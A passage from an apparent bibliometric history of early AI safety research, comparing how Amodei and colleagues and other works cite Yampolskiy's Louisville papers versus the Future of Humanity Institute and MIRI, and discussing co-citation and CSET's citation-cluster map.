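Both documents cite Yampolskiy and the institutes, but they cite the institutes far more often. Neither cites his Thessaloniki papers or his paper with Fox, and neither credits him with the name "AI safety". Amodei and colleagues describe it as a term common in public discussions.

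One of Yampolskiy's two entries is a 2016 paper with Kramár and James Babcock, which is too late for the corpus. The other is his paper on utility functions, cited as one of five works on "wireheading", in which a system tampers with the source of its own reward. That paper appeared in the special issue edited by Müller. So the only 2010–2014 paper by Yampolskiy that this machine learning group cited came out of a Future of Humanity Institute event, though the group may have found it some other way.

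Amodei and colleagues make more substantial use of the mathematical papers. They cite Ring and Orseau in three places and propose building more realistic versions of that paper's "delusion box", which lets an agent alter what it perceives. They also cite Hibbard for ways to keep an agent from tampering with its reward. Under the codes used earlier, these citations are methods or precedents, whereas the one to Yampolskiy, in a list of five, is closer to an acknowledgement.

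One of the two references to Orseau is to a 2016 paper he wrote with Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute, about five years after his own first papers on the subject. The separate-strand hypothesis predicted this order for authors who began independently.

In their related work section, Amodei and colleagues place the two institutes in a "Futurist Community" and say that these had not focused much on modern machine learning. They also credit MIRI with studying wireheading, the topic for which they cite Yampolskiy, so they evidently saw him and MIRI as working on at least one common problem. However, they don't include him in that group or any other they name, which might suggest that they considered him separate from the institutes.

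They say that informal online writing by two of them, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, inspired parts of their paper. A database might not index those web pages either.

### Co-citation

Two works are co-cited when a later paper cites both. Co-citation can keep growing for decades as new papers appear, whereas bibliographic coupling is fixed by the two works' own reference lists. If later authors often cite the Louisville and institute papers together, they probably regard them as one literature.

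All three documents in the hand count cite work by both Yampolskiy and institute staff. But two of them had an author or editor at the Future of Humanity Institute, which leaves one document by people without a post at either institute. Co-citations by Yampolskiy himself should not count either. For example, his 2022 paper cites his survey with Sotala alongside the 2015 agenda and the 2016 paper.

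Famous works also create co-citations by chance. The expected number is:

expected co-citations = (papers citing A × papers citing B) / all papers in the later literature

In a hypothetical set of 500 later papers, 300 cite *Superintelligence* and 50 cite *Leakproofing the singularity*. If the two citations were unrelated, we would expect 300 × 50 / 500 = 30 papers to cite both. Finding 35 would mean little, but finding only five would suggest that the two works had different readers or served different purposes.

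Russell and colleagues cite Yampolskiy and Bostrom within a few lines of each other on a single question. This is much better evidence that they saw one literature than two entries far apart in a long bibliography would be. Coders should therefore record whether two citations appear in the same sentence, the same section or only the same reference list.

Different versions of the same paper cause errors here as well. The 2015 agenda cites Weld and Etzioni's call to arms as a technical report, while the 2016 paper cites the version in the proceedings of a conference held the same year as the report. A program that treated these as different works would undercount how often later authors cite Weld and Etzioni together with Bostrom.

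*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a later survey, also groups these documents, listing MIRI's research agenda, the 2015 agenda and the 2016 paper as related research agendas. Andrew Critch, one of its two authors, had worked at MIRI, so the list is further evidence of how people close to the institutes saw the field. A similar list from a researcher with no such history would be stronger evidence.

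### What a map of science can show

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, applies the same reasoning to millions of papers with a map that sorts them into clusters according to how they cite each other. Toner and Acharya (2022) used this map in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* to look for three kinds of research: making AI systems robust, making them interpretable, and getting them to learn what people want.

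They first used keywords to find 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers matched the keywords and at least half were about AI. After reading titles from each cluster, they kept 13. They then used random samples to estimate the share of relevant papers in each, and dropped clusters below 40%. The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197 papers.

The most useful result for the early literature is a ninth cluster, described in an appendix, of 1,268 papers on AI risk, superintelligence and the future of AI. About 41% of them seemed relevant to AI safety. The cluster's four most-cited works are Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2016 machine learning paper, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, a 1988 book on robotics. At this scale, a book by the founder of one of the institutes belongs to the same citation community as a paper by machine learning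 researchers.

But the cluster is too broad to settle the question. Toner and Acharya call it a "grab bag" and suspect that many authors cite Moravec only for his observation that perception is harder for machines than abstract reasoning. Kurzweil's optimistic forecasts and the 2016 paper share a cluster, so Yampolskiy's papers and the institutes' could too, even if they had mostly different readers.

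The study also has several features that hide the early period:

- The keywords include "superintelligence", "wireheading" and "corrigibility", but not "AI safety", "Friendly AI" or "machine ethics".
- Toner and Acharya chose clusters by reading titles from the previous five years, so the early papers had no influence on the selection.
- The robustness clusters have almost no papers from before 2014.
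- A corpus of 40 papers would be about 3% of the ninth cluster even if all of them were in it.

Citation clusters also can't show why people did the research. The clusters on learning what people want go back to work such as Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's "Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2000), which both the 2015 agenda and the 2016 paper cite for a possible technique. Toner and Acharya thought that many researchers in those clusters had other aims, such as making robots more responsive to individual users. A citation map may correctly trace a method to robotics without showing that someone later adopted it because they worried about superintelligence.

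CSET also updated the map in 2021, so the study's clusters no longer exist in their original form, though each has a close match in the new version. For one cluster on learning from people, the study gives two estimates of the share of relevant papers, 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix. This gap is larger than the stated margin of 10 percentage points.

A better use of the map would be to record which cluster each corpus paper is in and check whether the Louisville papers fall with the institutes' papers or with machine ethics. Repeating this after the map is updated would show whether the result depends on one version of the clusters. A method that puts each paper in only one cluster would still obscure a paper's links to a second field.

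### Reception and origin

A valid objection to all this evidence is that later readers can't change where a paper came from. Co-citation doesn't prove descent. Both the 2015 agenda and the 2016 paper cite Weld and Etzioni together with Bostrom and MIRI, but Weld and Etzioni can't have taken their ideas from organisations founded years after they published.

The opposite mistake is also possible. If an author took a problem directly from the Singularity Institute and published in a journal whose readers had never heard of the institute, later citations of the paper would look independent even though the paper was not.

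Readers also tend to cite a convenient summary instead of the works it summarises. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the 2016 paper as a survey of "a body of 170 papers". That is the number of entries in the 2016 paper's reference list, which includes open letters, statistics textbooks and a recording of a Super Mario game. Someone who cites only the 2016 paper for wireheading does not credit Ring and Orseau, Dewey or Yampolskiy, so these researchers' citation counts understate how widely their ideas spread.

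Later citations still bear on whether there was a separate strand, because the definition includes readers. The most informative citations were made before 2015 by people with no tie to the institutes, who did not yet have *Superintelligence* or the open letter as a guide to which papers belonged together. Citations from any year are nearly irrelevant to whether the authors identified the problem separately.
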